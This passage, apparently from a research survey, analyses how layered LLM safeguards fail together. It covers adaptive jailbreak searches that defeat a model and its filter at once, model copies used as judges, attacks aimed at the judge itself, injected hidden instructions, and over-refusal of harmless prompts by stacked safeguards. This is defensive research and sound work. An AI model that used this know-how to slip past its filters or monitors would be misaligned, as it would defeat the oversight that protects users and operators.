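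A simple rule list can thus add more to a language model than a second language model does, but only where the rules are good. The rules missed 53% of actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which they did not target. Yang detected no correlation between the rules' failures and the judges', but he could not establish that they fail independently. On another research team's collection of risky commands, where every defence missed most cases, the failures of the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang also could not determine from his data why the judges' failures overlapped with each other. Shared difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess overlap, depending on how he measured it. No one in these tests adapted attacks to the defences.

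### An attacker who searches for the overlap

A joint failure rate is an average over a set of prompts, and an attacker can choose different ones. In the invented example, an attacker who sends only persuasion prompts raises the joint failure rate from 0.05 to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, which cuts the expected number of attempts from 20 to about 4. Failures within that group are independent, so a tester who looked only at persuasion prompts would find a correlation of zero. The attacker does better by leaving out the prompts that both models handle well.

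An adaptive attacker goes further and adjusts individual prompts, keeping the changes that bring them closer to defeating both models. The effort needed to find a prompt that defeats both then matters more than how common such prompts are in a benchmark. Once the attacker finds one, they can reuse it and share it until the operator blocks it. Even when two models fail independently on average, some prompts defeat both (2% in the worked example), and an attacker can search for them.

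Littlewood and Strigini describe an attacker who wants to get into several servers. The effort grows with the number of servers if the attacker has to guess a different password for each, but hardly grows if one defect opens them all. A filter likewise adds the most protection when the attacker has to solve a separate problem to get past it.

Adaptive attackers have beaten many published defences, including twelve in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). McKenzie and colleagues, whose work Alotaibi and Ahmed cite, beat a layered pipeline by breaking its stages one after another.

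*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which proposes new ways of detecting prompt injection, argues that independent detection signals make an attacker's job harder because one prompt has to evade all of them at once. A filter that can only allow or block usually helps, because it removes some of the prompts that jailbreak the primary model and never adds any. But an attacker who searches may still find one that remains. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested combined defences against inputs altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify them. An adaptive attacker beat every combination, including one made of three independent defences, with alterations that were still small.

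### Same requests, same prompts, assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed's study measures overlap for jailbreaks with an attacker who adapts. They distinguish three quantities that earlier work had tended to run together:

- **Same requests:** whether the same harmful requests can get past two safeguards when the attacker writes a different prompt for each.
- **Same prompts:** whether two safeguards fail on the same text. The formula for joint failure is about this quantity.
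- **Assembled system:** how often an attacker succeeds against all the safeguards working together.

None of these measures can replace another. In the bookshop example, a customer could get the same request past the filter by writing it in Welsh and past the chatbot by using an English role-play, yet have no single prompt that worked on both. The overlap would be complete if measured by shared requests, but zero if measured by shared prompts.

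Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training, and repeated the work on Llama 2 7B, a more cautious model from the same year. One safeguard was a trained filter with 8 billion parameters that checked both prompts and replies. Two were activation probes, one reading a middle layer and the other an early layer. Two more blocked text with unusual statistics. The last two changed how the model answered. One added an instruction encouraging it to refuse, and the other ran several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returned an answer from the majority. For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers used an automated search to look for a working prompt, and they gave the search the identity of the safeguard. They ran every search three times.

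To measure whether safeguards fail on the same requests, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 requests got past each safeguard on Vicuna and calculated the correlation for every pair. Some correlation is expected even without a shared weakness, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. As a control, they repeated the attack with no safeguard, and the successes in two such runs correlated at 0.620 on average. The 15 pairs of safeguards without the trained filter had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. The highest was only 0.026 above the control, far less than the uncertainty in the estimates. They could not distinguish any pair of safeguards from the control.

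This result gives no reason to attribute the overlap to the combination of safeguards, but it doesn't show that they fail independently, because 0.62 is far from 0. After adjustment for how easily the unprotected model answered each request, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Pairs that included the trained filter had correlations of 0.11 or less, but the filter failed so rarely that there were few failures to compare. A low correlation for a very strong filter is therefore weak evidence of independence.

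To measure failures on the same prompts, the study pooled 800 prompts from the searches against Vicuna and gave them all to every safeguard. The trained filter blocked 786. One of the statistical filters and the early-layer probe blocked none, so their failures had a correlation of 1, both with each other and with having no safeguard at all. Without the no-safeguard comparison, this correlation could be mistaken for a shared blind spot, when in fact neither safeguard had blocked anything.

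The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form, but none of the 300 prompts from searches designed to evade it. A probe that performs well on a fixed set of prompts can therefore fail once an attacker adapts to it.

### How much the layers added

Alotaibi and Ahmed then used a second kind of attack, in which a language model rewrote its prompts based on the replies. This attack used about 24 prompts per request, compared with about 720 for the original search. The table shows attack success on Vicuna with each safeguard on its own.

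| Safeguard | Automated search | Rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Trained filter | 3% | 19% |
| Instruction encouraging refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Voting over altered copies | 65% | 19% |
| Activation probes | 73–75% | 21% |
| Statistical filters | 72–74% | 24% |

The trained filter was by far the best safeguard against the automated search, but the rewriting attack got past it much more often, with far fewer attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the filter recognised the search's prompts as jailbreak attempts, while the rewritten requests looked harmless. They add that the filter is still useful because 81% of rewriting attempts failed against it. However, 78% failed with no safeguard, so the filter seems to have contributed little against rewriting. The attacker searched separately in each case, so the two figures come from different prompts. The instruction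 encouraging refusal had no effect on the automated search but was the best safeguard against rewriting. A filter's strength, and its overlap with the primary model, can therefore only be stated for a particular attack.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the automated search against all seven safeguards together, it succeeded on 2% of requests, compared with 3% against the trained filter alone. The difference is too small to show that the other six added anything. Without the trained filter, the other six together let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted 47% by counting the requests that got past every one of the six separately. On Llama 2, the six let through 6%, compared with a prediction of 1%.

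They attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the search may explain part of it. If two searches against unprotected Vicuna each succeeded on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on only 67% by the formula. A prediction that requires success in several separate searches is therefore too low even without any safeguards. Such a prediction is a bad way to estimate the safety of a layered system, whatever the reason for the gap.

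Multiplying the six success rates would have been even worse, giving about 14%, because each rate already includes the primary model's refusals and the product counts them six times.

The study used two old, small target models and only one trained filter. It included no prompted filter, so the results don't directly show how a filter that reads the primary model's instructions would fare. The tests on shared prompts were run only once. When the automated grader judged the same response twice, its verdict changed in about 5% of cases. One of the researchers read 618 responses, mostly difficult cases, and counted 494 as harmful, while the automated graders had counted 402. Errors of this size can't explain the difference between 74% and 3%, but they make the smaller differences uncertain. In an earlier version of the study, some searches also shared the same random choices, which made safeguards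 look more alike than they were. Alotaibi and Ahmed corrected this.

### The price in false refusals

If a filter blocks 5% of harmless prompts and the primary model refuses 4%, together they reject between 5% and 9%. The total is lower when they wrongly reject the same prompts. Two models that make very different mistakes stop more attacks together than two that make similar ones, but they also reject more harmless prompts.

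Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false refusals on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. Vicuna refused 8% of them on its own and 26% with only the trained filter added. They predicted that all seven safeguards together would refuse 60%, the share that at least one safeguard had refused on its own. The combined system refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no single safeguard had refused. It also refused 398 of a separate set of 400 harmless prompts.

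They trace the extra refusals to the two safeguards that change how the model answers. A filter that only allows or blocks prompts doesn't change the primary model's answers, so it shouldn't create refusals in this way, but it can still block harmless prompts itself. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports a test in which a single prompt filter cut the share of harmful prompts answered from 73.2% to 2.4% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.2% to 10.8%. The harmful prompts came from standard benchmarks, so the test doesn't show how well the filter would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

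Luo and Han (2026) are more optimistic about layered defences in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They tested 19 attacks and 15 defences, giving the attacks fixed numbers of attempts, and found that well-chosen combinations of defences made the model much safer with little loss of usefulness. Both results can be right, because Luo and Han measured usefulness by the quality of answers to ordinary instructions, while Alotaibi and Ahmed used harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. A filter that blocks such prompts might have little effect on a cooking website but make a chatbot for toxicologists useless.

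A fair test also has to compare the second layer with what the operator could do without it, such as moving the threshold on an existing classifier, as Barnes suggested. The second layer is worth having if it stops more attacks than a stricter threshold would while refusing the same number of harmless prompts.

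## When the filter is a copy of the primary model

A filter is most like the primary model when it is a copy of that model, with the same weights but a different task. In an early example, Armstrong and Gorman used ChatGPT to judge prompts meant for ChatGPT. A copy is convenient because an operator who already has a capable model only needs to write a second set of instructions. There are two opposing views of how much protection a copy adds.

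On one view, a model that can be fooled when answering can also be fooled when judging. The copy learned from the same text as the primary model, so it reads the same languages and formats badly. It also has the same tendency to follow instructions, which the operator can't just remove because a prompted filter works only by following instructions. An attacker who spends weeks finding out what works on the chatbot is therefore learning about the filter too. Writing for the security vendor HiddenLayer, McCauley and Schulz (2025) claimed in *Same Model, Different Hat* that the language-model judges in OpenAI's Guardrails, a toolkit of safety checks for developers, are vulnerable to prompt injection whenever the underlying model is. They reported getting harmful output past the model and its judge at once.

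On the other view, a model can recognise a harmful request more easily than it can resist one while trying to help. Blocking a request doesn't conflict with a filter's task, and most jailbreaks are designed for a model that answers. A prompt that gets a chatbot to play a villain gives the filter no particular reason to classify the prompt as harmless. To get past both, an attacker needs a single prompt that makes one copy of the model label it harmless and the other copy comply with it.

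One objection to the second view is that the primary model reads the prompt too, so it should already refuse if harm is so easy to recognise. But Zhao and colleagues found that a model can detect harm without refusing, so the copy may identify a harmful prompt when asked about it directly, even if the primary model complied.

### A copy that checks the reply

Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Self Defense*, had a copy of the primary model judge its reply instead of the user's prompt. They collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. They asked each model whether each reply was harmful, putting the question either before or after the reply.

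Each model caught 96% of its own harmful replies when the question came first and 98% when it came last. GPT-3.5 flagged none of its harmless replies. Llama 2 flagged 42% of its harmless replies when the question came first, including one on how to open a spreadsheet, but only 9% when it came last. Moving the question removed most of Llama 2's false alarms without any change to its weights.

Phute and colleagues concluded that their method reduced attack success to virtually zero, but their tests were easier than real attacks. They hand-picked Llama 2 replies that were explicitly harmful and therefore easy to recognise, and none of the replies was designed to fool the filter. They also wanted to include an automated jailbreak but could not reproduce it.

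Each model also checked the other's replies, and caught all of the harmful ones, compared with 96–98% of its own. With 50 replies, that is a difference of one or two, too small to show that a copy of a model is worse at catching that model's harmful replies. Llama 2 also flagged between 38% and 80% of GPT-3.5's harmless replies, which makes its perfect score less impressive.

A copy that reads only the primary model's reply doesn't receive the attacker's wording that made the primary model less likely to refuse. A reply that is useful to the attacker will also usually state the harmful content openly. To fool the copy, the attacker has to take the extra step of getting the primary model to write something that the copy misreads or obeys, which a jailbroken model may do. If the operator also gives the copy the prompt for context, the attacker's wording reaches it directly.

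A copy that checks the prompt has a harder task because it receives the attacker's full wording, including any instructions meant for the filter, and may have to infer the harm from a request that only hints at it.

*HARC* gives some internal evidence for this difference, from measurements of harm and refusal signals inside a model under three kinds of jailbreak. While the model was reading the prompt, a well-known role-play template lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. Prompts rewritten by another language model lowered the harm signal. Requests presented as programming tasks lowered both, so that they looked much like harmless prompts. Once the model was writing its reply, both signals came back strongly for the first two kinds and partly for the third, but the model was already complying and they came too late to stop it. A filter can still act at that point if the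 system holds the reply back. However, these signals were measured in the model that was answering, so they don't show what verdict a copy would give.

### A copy that checks the prompt

In *SELFDEFEND*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) sent each prompt to two copies of the same model at once. One copy answered while the other checked the prompt, and the system held back the answer until the check was finished. This usually added no delay, because the checker had to write only "No" if it found nothing wrong. In three of the four versions they tested, more than 95% of ordinary prompts were not delayed.

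The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each guarded by a copy of itself, with no operator instructions for the primary model. The filter was given one of two instructions. Under the "direct" instruction, the filter was to quote any part of the prompt that might break its safety policies or be a jailbreak attempt. Under the "intent" instruction, which included two worked examples, it was to summarise what the user really wanted before judging.

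The test prompts covered ten kinds of jailbreak: 1,000 prompts written by people, 315 harmful requests in Bengali, and 100 prompts from each of eight automated methods. The table gives averages over the ten kinds, calculated from the published results. The column for independent failures shows the share of prompts that jailbroke the primary model times the share that the filter passed, calculated for each kind and then averaged.

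| Model and filter instruction | Jailbreaks unfiltered model | Passes filter | Defeats both, if independent | Defeats both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct | 65% | 88% | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5, intent | 65% | 32% | 22% | 24% |
| GPT-4, direct | 32% | 7% | 4% | 5% |
| GPT-4, intent | 32% | 15% | 6% | 9% |

With the direct instruction, GPT-3.5 let through 88% of the jailbreak prompts as a filter, compared with the 65% that worked on it when it was answering. With the intent instruction and the same weights, it let through 32%. The direct instruction worked better for GPT-4. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that the direct instruction relies more on a model's own ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, while the intent instruction helps a weaker model reason about them.

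Some large failures don't show up in the averages. Against one method that disguises the wording of a request, the better GPT-3.5 filter reduced attack success only from 78% to 71%. GPT-4's filter with the direct instruction passed 14% of the Bengali prompts, although GPT-4 without a filter gave unsafe answers to only 8%. Only 1% of the Bengali prompts defeated both, so the filter still stopped most of the prompts that would have got unsafe answers, even though it was weaker than the primary model.

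With the direct instruction, GPT-4 answered slightly fewer harmless prompts, 94.6% of 805, down from 97.3%. These prompts were everyday questions and coding tasks, however, and did not resemble harmful ones.

A copy of the primary model can be a better filter than a separate model. Llama Guard 3, a small specialist model, let through an average of 27% of the jailbreak prompts used against GPT-4, compared with 7% for a copy of GPT-4. For the prompts used against GPT-3.5, a weaker model, Llama Guard 3 again let through 27%, while the better of the two GPT-3.5 filters let through 32%.

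### How often both copies failed on the same prompt

For GPT-3.5, the measured joint failure rate is close to the rate expected if the filter and the primary model failed independently (last two columns of the table). Within each kind of jailbreak, the filter was almost as likely to block a prompt that would have worked on the primary model as one that wouldn't.

For GPT-4, the measured rates are about 40% and 50% higher than independence would predict, before rounding. Much of the excess comes from two methods in which another language model rewrites the prompt based on the target's replies. With one of these methods, 33% of the prompts jailbroke GPT-4, 11% passed the direct filter, and 10% did both. If the failures were independent, less than 4% would have done both. Almost every prompt that passed the filter also jailbroke the primary model. The correlation between the failures is about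 0.43, and the highest possible value for these rates is 0.50.

The scoring may account for some of this apparent shared weakness. For most of the tests, Wang, Wu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. But rewriting a harmful request can make it harmless. A good filter would then pass the prompt, the primary model would answer it, and the test would record a joint failure even though nothing had gone wrong. There were also only 100 prompts for each method.

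### Attacks aimed at the judge

The attacks in those tests were designed to jailbreak a model that answers, so they don't show what happens when an attacker also targets the filter. Wang, Wu and colleagues attacked filters directly. An automated search with access to the judging model's internals fooled the LLM Self Defense judge in 99% of cases, and a second method without that access fooled it in 82%. Both rates are far above the virtually zero originally claimed. However, the search appears to have controlled the text that the judge read, which a user can do when the filter checks prompts but not when it checks replies.

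The same attacks were much less successful against two filters that Wang, Wu and colleagues had fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B on GPT-4's verdicts. One filter was trained on verdicts given under the direct instruction and the other on those given under the intent instruction. The search with access to internals fooled them in 8% and 9% of cases, and the other method never fooled either.

They then put these filters in front of the chat version of Llama 2 7B, so the filters were closely related to the primary model but no longer copies of it. They tested three attack methods designed to defeat both models with one prompt, working on each model separately. The attacks jailbroke the primary model in 43–100% of cases. With the direct filter, 11–32% of attacks defeated both models, but with the intent filter only 1–4% did. Both filters came from the same base model and were trained on verdicts on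 the same prompts, which suggests that the difference came from what each had learned to do with a prompt.

An attack can also search for prompts that work against the filter and the primary model together. One rewriting method produced prompts for GPT-3.5 alone, and these succeeded in 7% of cases when the direct filter was added. When the method could adjust its prompts to the filtered system, it succeeded in 22%. A test that used only prompts collected beforehand would have missed about two thirds of those successes.

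### Detecting everything and flagging too much

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) contrast answering with judging in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*. They gave GPT-4 seven ordinary tasks, such as summarising a text or detecting spam, and hid an instruction for another task in the material. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely GPT-4's response matched the one it gave when asked to do the hidden task directly. With no defence, the average score was between 0.85 and 0.88, depending on the original task, so GPT-4 was mostly doing what the attacker wanted.

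They then asked GPT-4 whether it would allow each text to be sent to a superintelligent chatbot, using almost the same wording as Armstrong and Gorman but leaving out the part about Yudkowsky. The share of attacks GPT-4 missed was 0.00, to two decimal places, on all seven tasks. GPT-4 could apparently spot all the hidden instructions when judging the texts, even though it usually obeyed them when doing a task.

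But GPT-4 also flagged between 15% and 93% of the clean texts. The rates were highest for hate speech and spam detection, where some of the clean texts are themselves abusive or unwanted. Liu and colleagues suspected that training had made the model too cautious. The result fits the view that judging is easier, but doesn't show that GPT-4 could reliably distinguish attacks from harmless text.

Another method in the benchmark uses the copy's vulnerability to detect attacks. The system tells the copy to repeat a secret string and ignore the text that follows. If the copy fails to repeat the string, the text has probably overridden that instruction, so the system flags the text. The copy only needs to be vulnerable to the attack, not to recognise it. If models with identical weights always fell for the same attacks, this method should be very reliable.

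The copy missed at most 12% of attacks on any task when tested against the strongest attack in the benchmark, which combined several techniques. It flagged clean texts on only one task, where it flagged 7% of them. It was much less reliable against simpler attacks. On the grammar-correction task, it missed between 53% and 86% of attacks from three of the four simpler types. The copy repeated its secret string as instructed when given the texts it missed, but most of them still got GPT-4, the same model with a different instruction, to perform the attacker's task.

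This is a problem for both views. It contradicts the idea that a text which controls the model in one role will control it in every other. But in this case the difference between roles helped the attacker, because the copy's resistance made the text look safe.

### General models as filters since 2025

Newer general models can make good filters with no special training. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) compared specialised detection systems with several leading general models that were simply told to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. The general models did better than all the specialised systems on the paper's overall score, with GPT-4 highest at 0.926. The specialised systems often flagged text that resembled known jailbreaks and missed harmful requests in unfamiliar formats. The general models also had uneven results, handling story-based jailbreaks well but struggling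 with some other kinds.

These results support using a capable model as a filter, but they measure only detection, so they don't show whether the filter should be a copy of the primary model.

*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) tested filters on prompt injection at three levels of difficulty. PromptArmor, an existing filter made from a general-purpose model, missed 3.7% of attacks that used familiar techniques. It missed 12% when the tests added new techniques, and 35% when the prompts also mixed several tasks. At the hardest level, it also flagged 12% of harmless prompts.

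Their own filter uses a general model to list the tasks in the operator's instructions and in the user's text, then flags any user task unrelated to the operator's. On their benchmark, it missed about 0.1% of attacks with either GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-5 mini. False alarms fell from 14% with GPT-4.1 mini to about 0.1% with GPT-5 mini, which Wang, Zhang and Gu attribute to GPT-5 mini's better summaries. They found GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller model, too weak to detect complex injections reliably. On AgentDojo, another team's benchmark of tasks for AI agents, the filter missed 5.3% of attacks with GPT-4.1 mini and 3.4% with GPT-5 mini.

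A stronger primary model may thus have a stronger filter, since the filter is a copy of it. But among the ten models in the 2023 benchmark, larger ones tended to be more vulnerable to injected instructions. Liu and colleagues thought this might be because larger models are better at following instructions in general. A copy that is better at following the filter's instructions could also be more likely to follow an attacker's.

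Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) directly tested copies as filters in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, guarding each of 11 models, including GPT-5, with a copy of itself. Average attack success fell from 61% to under 2% for one conspicuous type of jailbreak, but only from 57% to 43% for a type that reads like an ordinary question.

The filters passed 75% of the prompts that read like ordinary questions. If the filter and the primary model had failed independently, about 42% of those prompts would have defeated both, which is almost exactly the measured rate. So the filters did badly on this type because they passed most of the prompts, and there is little sign that they were more likely to pass the ones that worked on the primary model. An unrelated filter with the same pass rate and independent failures would have done no better.

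### What identical weights determine

A filter that is a copy of the primary model has the same weights, so it computes the same function. The two are guaranteed to give the same output only if their entire input is the same and the software picks tokens in the same way. Their inputs always differ, even though both contain the user's prompt, because the filter's input must also include instructions to judge that prompt.

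Identical weights do give the filter and the primary model the same abilities and knowledge. The filter can process any language or code that the primary model can, so it meets Wei and colleagues' demand that a safety mechanism be as sophisticated as the model it protects. But it may not use this ability when judging prompts, as GPT-4's results with Bengali show. It also shares the primary model's gaps in knowledge. If both lack the information that a certain combination of chemicals is dangerous, rewording the filter's instructions may not help unless the operator adds that fact.

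A copy also inherits any damage to the primary model's weights, such as the loss of judgement that *Behind Harmful Compliance* reports after fine-tuning on examples. In the same tests, removing the internal direction associated with refusal left Llama models almost as good at judging the requests as before, but made Qwen models somewhat worse. An operator who fine-tunes a chatbot and then uses a copy as its filter could therefore weaken both without noticing. Using the model from before fine-tuning as the filter would avoid this problem.

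Sharing weights with the primary model doesn't determine the filter's pass rate or how strongly the two models' failures correlate. Rewording the filter's instruction alone changed the pass rate greatly. In direct tests of copies, the two failed together anywhere from about as often as independence predicts to nearly as often as possible, depending on the model and the kind of jailbreak.

The claim that a copy must fail whenever the primary model does is therefore too strong. But the results don't show that a copy is as good as an equally capable model from another company. To find out, a tester would have to give both filters the same instructions, adapt the attacks to each, and run every prompt through the primary model as well. Phute and colleagues came closest by swapping the judges, but the replies they used weren't written to deceive either judge.

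## When the filter has read the primary model's instructions

A filter that has read the primary model's instructions can object to a request that is harmless in itself but outside the chatbot's job. However, if those instructions contain a mistake, both models may act on it. Reading the instructions doesn't by itself make the filter vulnerable to the same jailbreaks as the primary model. That depends more on the filter's weights and training, and on its own instructions for handling the text.

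A search of research papers found no controlled test comparing the same filter with and without the primary model's instructions, though one may exist. The evidence comes from related experiments, whose results are mixed.

### Four arrangements

Operators can give a filter the primary model's instructions in several ways, with different risks. The table starts with a filter that doesn't receive them.

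| Arrangement | What the filter receives | What it can detect | New error it can share with the primary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | The user's prompt | Harm or trickery visible in the prompt | None from the instructions |
| Instructions as reference | The prompt, and the instructions as material to judge it against | Requests that conflict with the instructions | False statements, gaps and exceptions in the instructions |
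| Instructions as orders | The primary model's instructions as its own, then the prompt | The same conflicts, if it still gives a verdict | The same errors, plus a tendency to play the assistant |
| Full exchange | Instructions, prompt, reply and often earlier messages | Replies that break the instructions, and harm spread over several messages | The same errors as a reference filter, plus being misled by the reply or earlier messages |

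*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a prompt-only filter. It labels each prompt safe or unsafe and scores it for each category of harm, and the operator decides what to do with the scores. A consumer chatbot and a research laboratory can therefore use the same filter with different thresholds. But changing the thresholds can't add a rule specific to one chatbot, such as a ban on discussing competitors' prices.

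An operator can also write the filter a short description of the chatbot's job, as Medo did in 2022, instead of giving it the chatbot's full instructions.

### An airline and a pharmacy

Suppose an airline's chatbot is instructed to help with bookings, baggage and flight times, and to decline everything else. A passenger asks it to write a best man's speech. The speech is harmless, so a prompt-only filter has no reason to block the request. If the chatbot writes it, this is a very mild jailbreak, because the passenger has got the model to produce something its instructions forbid.

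A filter that uses the instructions as a reference can detect that the prompt conflicts with them and block it. A filter that takes them as orders might also block the prompt, or it might answer as the airline's assistant, either declining politely without giving a verdict or starting to write the speech. A filter that receives the full conversation can also catch a passenger who first asks about flights to a wedding and then asks for the speech three messages later.

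Vague instructions help the filter less. If the instructions are only to "help passengers with their trip", writing a speech for a wedding abroad arguably counts, and the filter may interpret them as broadly as the chatbot does.

Suppose a pharmacy chain has a chatbot for its staff. According to its instructions, all users are verified staff and should get full answers about medicines. All users were verified staff when the operator wrote the instructions, but the chatbot has since moved to a page that anybody can open. A visitor claims to be a pharmacist and asks for details that the chain would give only to staff.

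A filter that sees only the prompt receives a sensitive question and a claim it can't check. It might block the prompt, but it would then also block the same question from a real pharmacist. A filter that has also read the primary model's instructions and treats them as true has good reason to let the prompt through, and the primary model answers for the same reason, so the visitor doesn't need clever wording.

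The sentence about verified staff prevents false refusals, but it makes the primary model and the filter fail together when the user is not verified staff. The filter could still check the sentence if it were instructed to treat statements about users as unverified claims. Given the full exchange, it might detect that the supposed pharmacist had earlier asked what a common prescription abbreviation means.

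### A shared premise or a shared technical weakness

In the pharmacy case, both models can read the prompt correctly and still make the wrong decision, because they start from the same false statement. This differs from a shared technical weakness, where both models would obey an instruction hidden in the prompt, or misread a language, regardless of what the operator has told them.

An operator can tell these apart by changing one thing at a time. If the pharmacy replaces its filter with another company's model but keeps the instructions, the visitor's prompt will probably still pass. If it keeps the filter and corrects the sentence about staff, the prompt may fail. If the prompt instead exploits a technical weakness, switching to a different model might stop it, but correcting the sentence would not.

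*BrowseSafe++* (2026) gives some evidence on technical weaknesses. It tested fifteen models on web pages containing hidden instructions, once while they carried out a task and once as detectors. When a model followed a hidden instruction, it flagged that instruction as a detector in 74% of cases and missed it in the other 26%. Results varied widely between models. On 20% of pages, Claude Sonnet 5 followed an instruction that it also flagged, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5. On 19% of pages, Llama 3.1 8B followed the instruction and failed to flag it. A copy of Sonnet 5 used as a filter would therefore have caught many of the instructions that Sonnet 5 followed, while a copy of Llama would have missed many of those that Llama followed.

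Changing the model can't be relied on to fix a shared premise, and the premise can outweigh the filter's other benefits. Suppose a prompt-only filter passes 20% of all jailbreak prompts. A filter with the instructions passes 5% of most jailbreak prompts, but 90% of those that rely on a false premise. The primary model would answer 10% of most jailbreak prompts and 90% of those that rely on the premise. If s is the share of prompts that rely on it, and failures are otherwise independent, the joint failure rates are

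prompt only: 0.2 × 0.9 × s + 0.2 × 0.1 × (1 − s)

with instructions: 0.9 × 0.9 × s + 0.05 × 0.1 × (1 − s).

When no prompts use the false premise, the joint failure rate is 0.005 if the filter has seen the instructions and 0.02 if it hasn't. The two rates are equal when about 2.3% of prompts use the premise. At 10%, the filter that has seen the instructions does worse, with a rate of 0.086 compared with 0.036. These numbers are invented, but they show how a filter that has seen the instructions could do better on a standard benchmark and worse against an attacker who has found the premise.

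### Why the instructions might make the filter worse

One reason to expect harm is that the filter takes on the gaps and exceptions in the instructions. If the operator forgot to forbid something, the filter has no conflict to detect. If the operator allowed an exception for medical staff, the filter may allow it to anyone who claims to be medical staff. But if the filter's own instructions forbid certain content regardless of what the operator allows, it can still block that content when the primary model's instructions don't mention it. The risk is greatest when the filter checks only whether the prompt complies with the operator's text.

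The filter may also obey the primary model's instructions instead of using them to assess prompts. Operators write these instructions as commands and often begin by telling the model who it is, so a prompted filter could start acting as the airline's assistant. Designers can reduce this risk by using a trained filter that can only return a score. They can also label the instructions as reference material, though a label won't reliably stop the filter from obeying the instructions.

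Third, the instructions give attackers more text to refer to. An attacker might claim that a request falls under a certain exception in the instructions, which means little to a filter that has never read them. Keeping the instructions secret is not much of a defence. For their study of how reliably models follow instructions, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took many of the instructions from two public collections of text that people had extracted from custom chatbots. However, a filter that has the instructions can check whether the exception exists, while a prompt-only filter can only judge whether the claim sounds plausible.

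### Why they might make it better

The main expected benefit is that the filter can detect conflicts with the instructions. Some attacks are hard to define without knowing what the instructions are. "Translate this into French" is an ordinary request to a general chatbot, but it may be a prompt injection if it appears in a document that the chatbot is supposed to summarise.

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's safety tools for AI agents, reports that the first version of Prompt Guard tried to detect attempts to divert a model from its goal. It produced too many false alarms because it lacked information about what the user wanted and what the application was for. Meta's developers narrowed the second version to explicit jailbreak techniques and left the rest to a separate checker that has a goal to compare with.

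Although the primary model also has the instructions and should notice the same conflicts, it often doesn't act on them. Mu and colleagues took the instructions for a text adventure game and added between 1 and 20 simple rules, each requiring certain text under certain conditions. They tested five models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, all since replaced by newer ones. Every model's pass rate fell towards zero as the number of rules grew, even though the test included no attacks or conflicting requests. The real instructions they collected averaged 5.1 rules.

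A filter can therefore help by checking those rules again. But a prompted filter also has its own rules to follow, and the results give no reason to assume that it will follow a longer list better than the primary model does. It does have the advantage of making only one decision.

### Comparing the prompt with the instructions

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built a trained filter for cases like the airline's. It receives the instructions S and the user's prompt U, and computes

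F(S, U) = 1 if U is off-topic for S, and 0 otherwise.

Researchers used GPT-4o to write more than two million pairs of instructions and prompts, half of them with off-topic prompts, and trained two small filters on a sample. One filter encodes the instructions and the prompt separately before comparing them, while the other reads them as one text.

On about 17,000 new pairs, the filter that read one text scored 0.99 on F1, a measure that combines the share of off-topic prompts caught with the share of flags that were correct. The other filter scored 0.97. Chua and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, which scored 0.91 when instructed to refuse off-topic questions itself and 0.97 when used to classify prompts as on-topic or off-topic. So a model may enforce the limits of a job better when judging prompts than when doing the job. However, the off-topic prompts were mostly ordinary ones, not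 attempts to fool the filter.

Chua and colleagues then took harmful prompts from other collections and paired each with randomly chosen instructions for a specialised chatbot. The filter that encoded the instructions and the prompt separately caught 99% of the prompts from HarmBench, compared with 83% for the filter that read them together. It also caught more on two other collections, 97% compared with 78% on one and 86% compared with 74% on the other. The filters were built from different models, so the gap may not come from how they read the texts.

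Random pairing made this test easier. A harmful chemistry question is clearly off-topic for a chatbot that explains healthcare policy, but not for a chemistry tutor. The filter can block a harmful prompt for being off-topic without detecting any harm. Chua and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that "off-topic" means very little if the instructions allow the chatbot to talk about anything.

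PromptSleuth, a filter by Wang and colleagues that flags user tasks unrelated to the operator's, has the same limit. It compares task summaries of two to five words, so even if an attacker disguises the wording, the summary may still show that sending a password is unrelated to managing email.

This fails when the attacker's task resembles the operator's. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, one task is to book the cheapest hotel and an injected task is to book the most expensive one. Wang and colleagues attribute other misses to summaries that treat writing an email and sending one as the same task. They conclude that the filter depends strongly on precise instructions, but also report that it still worked well with general ones. An exception in the instructions would cause a similar problem, because a request that claims the exception is on-topic by design.

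Smaller models also mistook material they were given for tasks. Wang and colleagues compared four models on 57 harmless inputs and 43 attacks. GPT-4.1 nano missed 44% of the attacks, often because it listed parts of the data as tasks. GPT-5 nano missed only 2%, but sometimes listed parts of the system prompt as tasks. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini made no errors on this small sample. Asking GPT-4.1 mini for written reasoning raised its miss rate from 0% to 15%, so Miles's advice to have a filter reason before answering doesn't always help.

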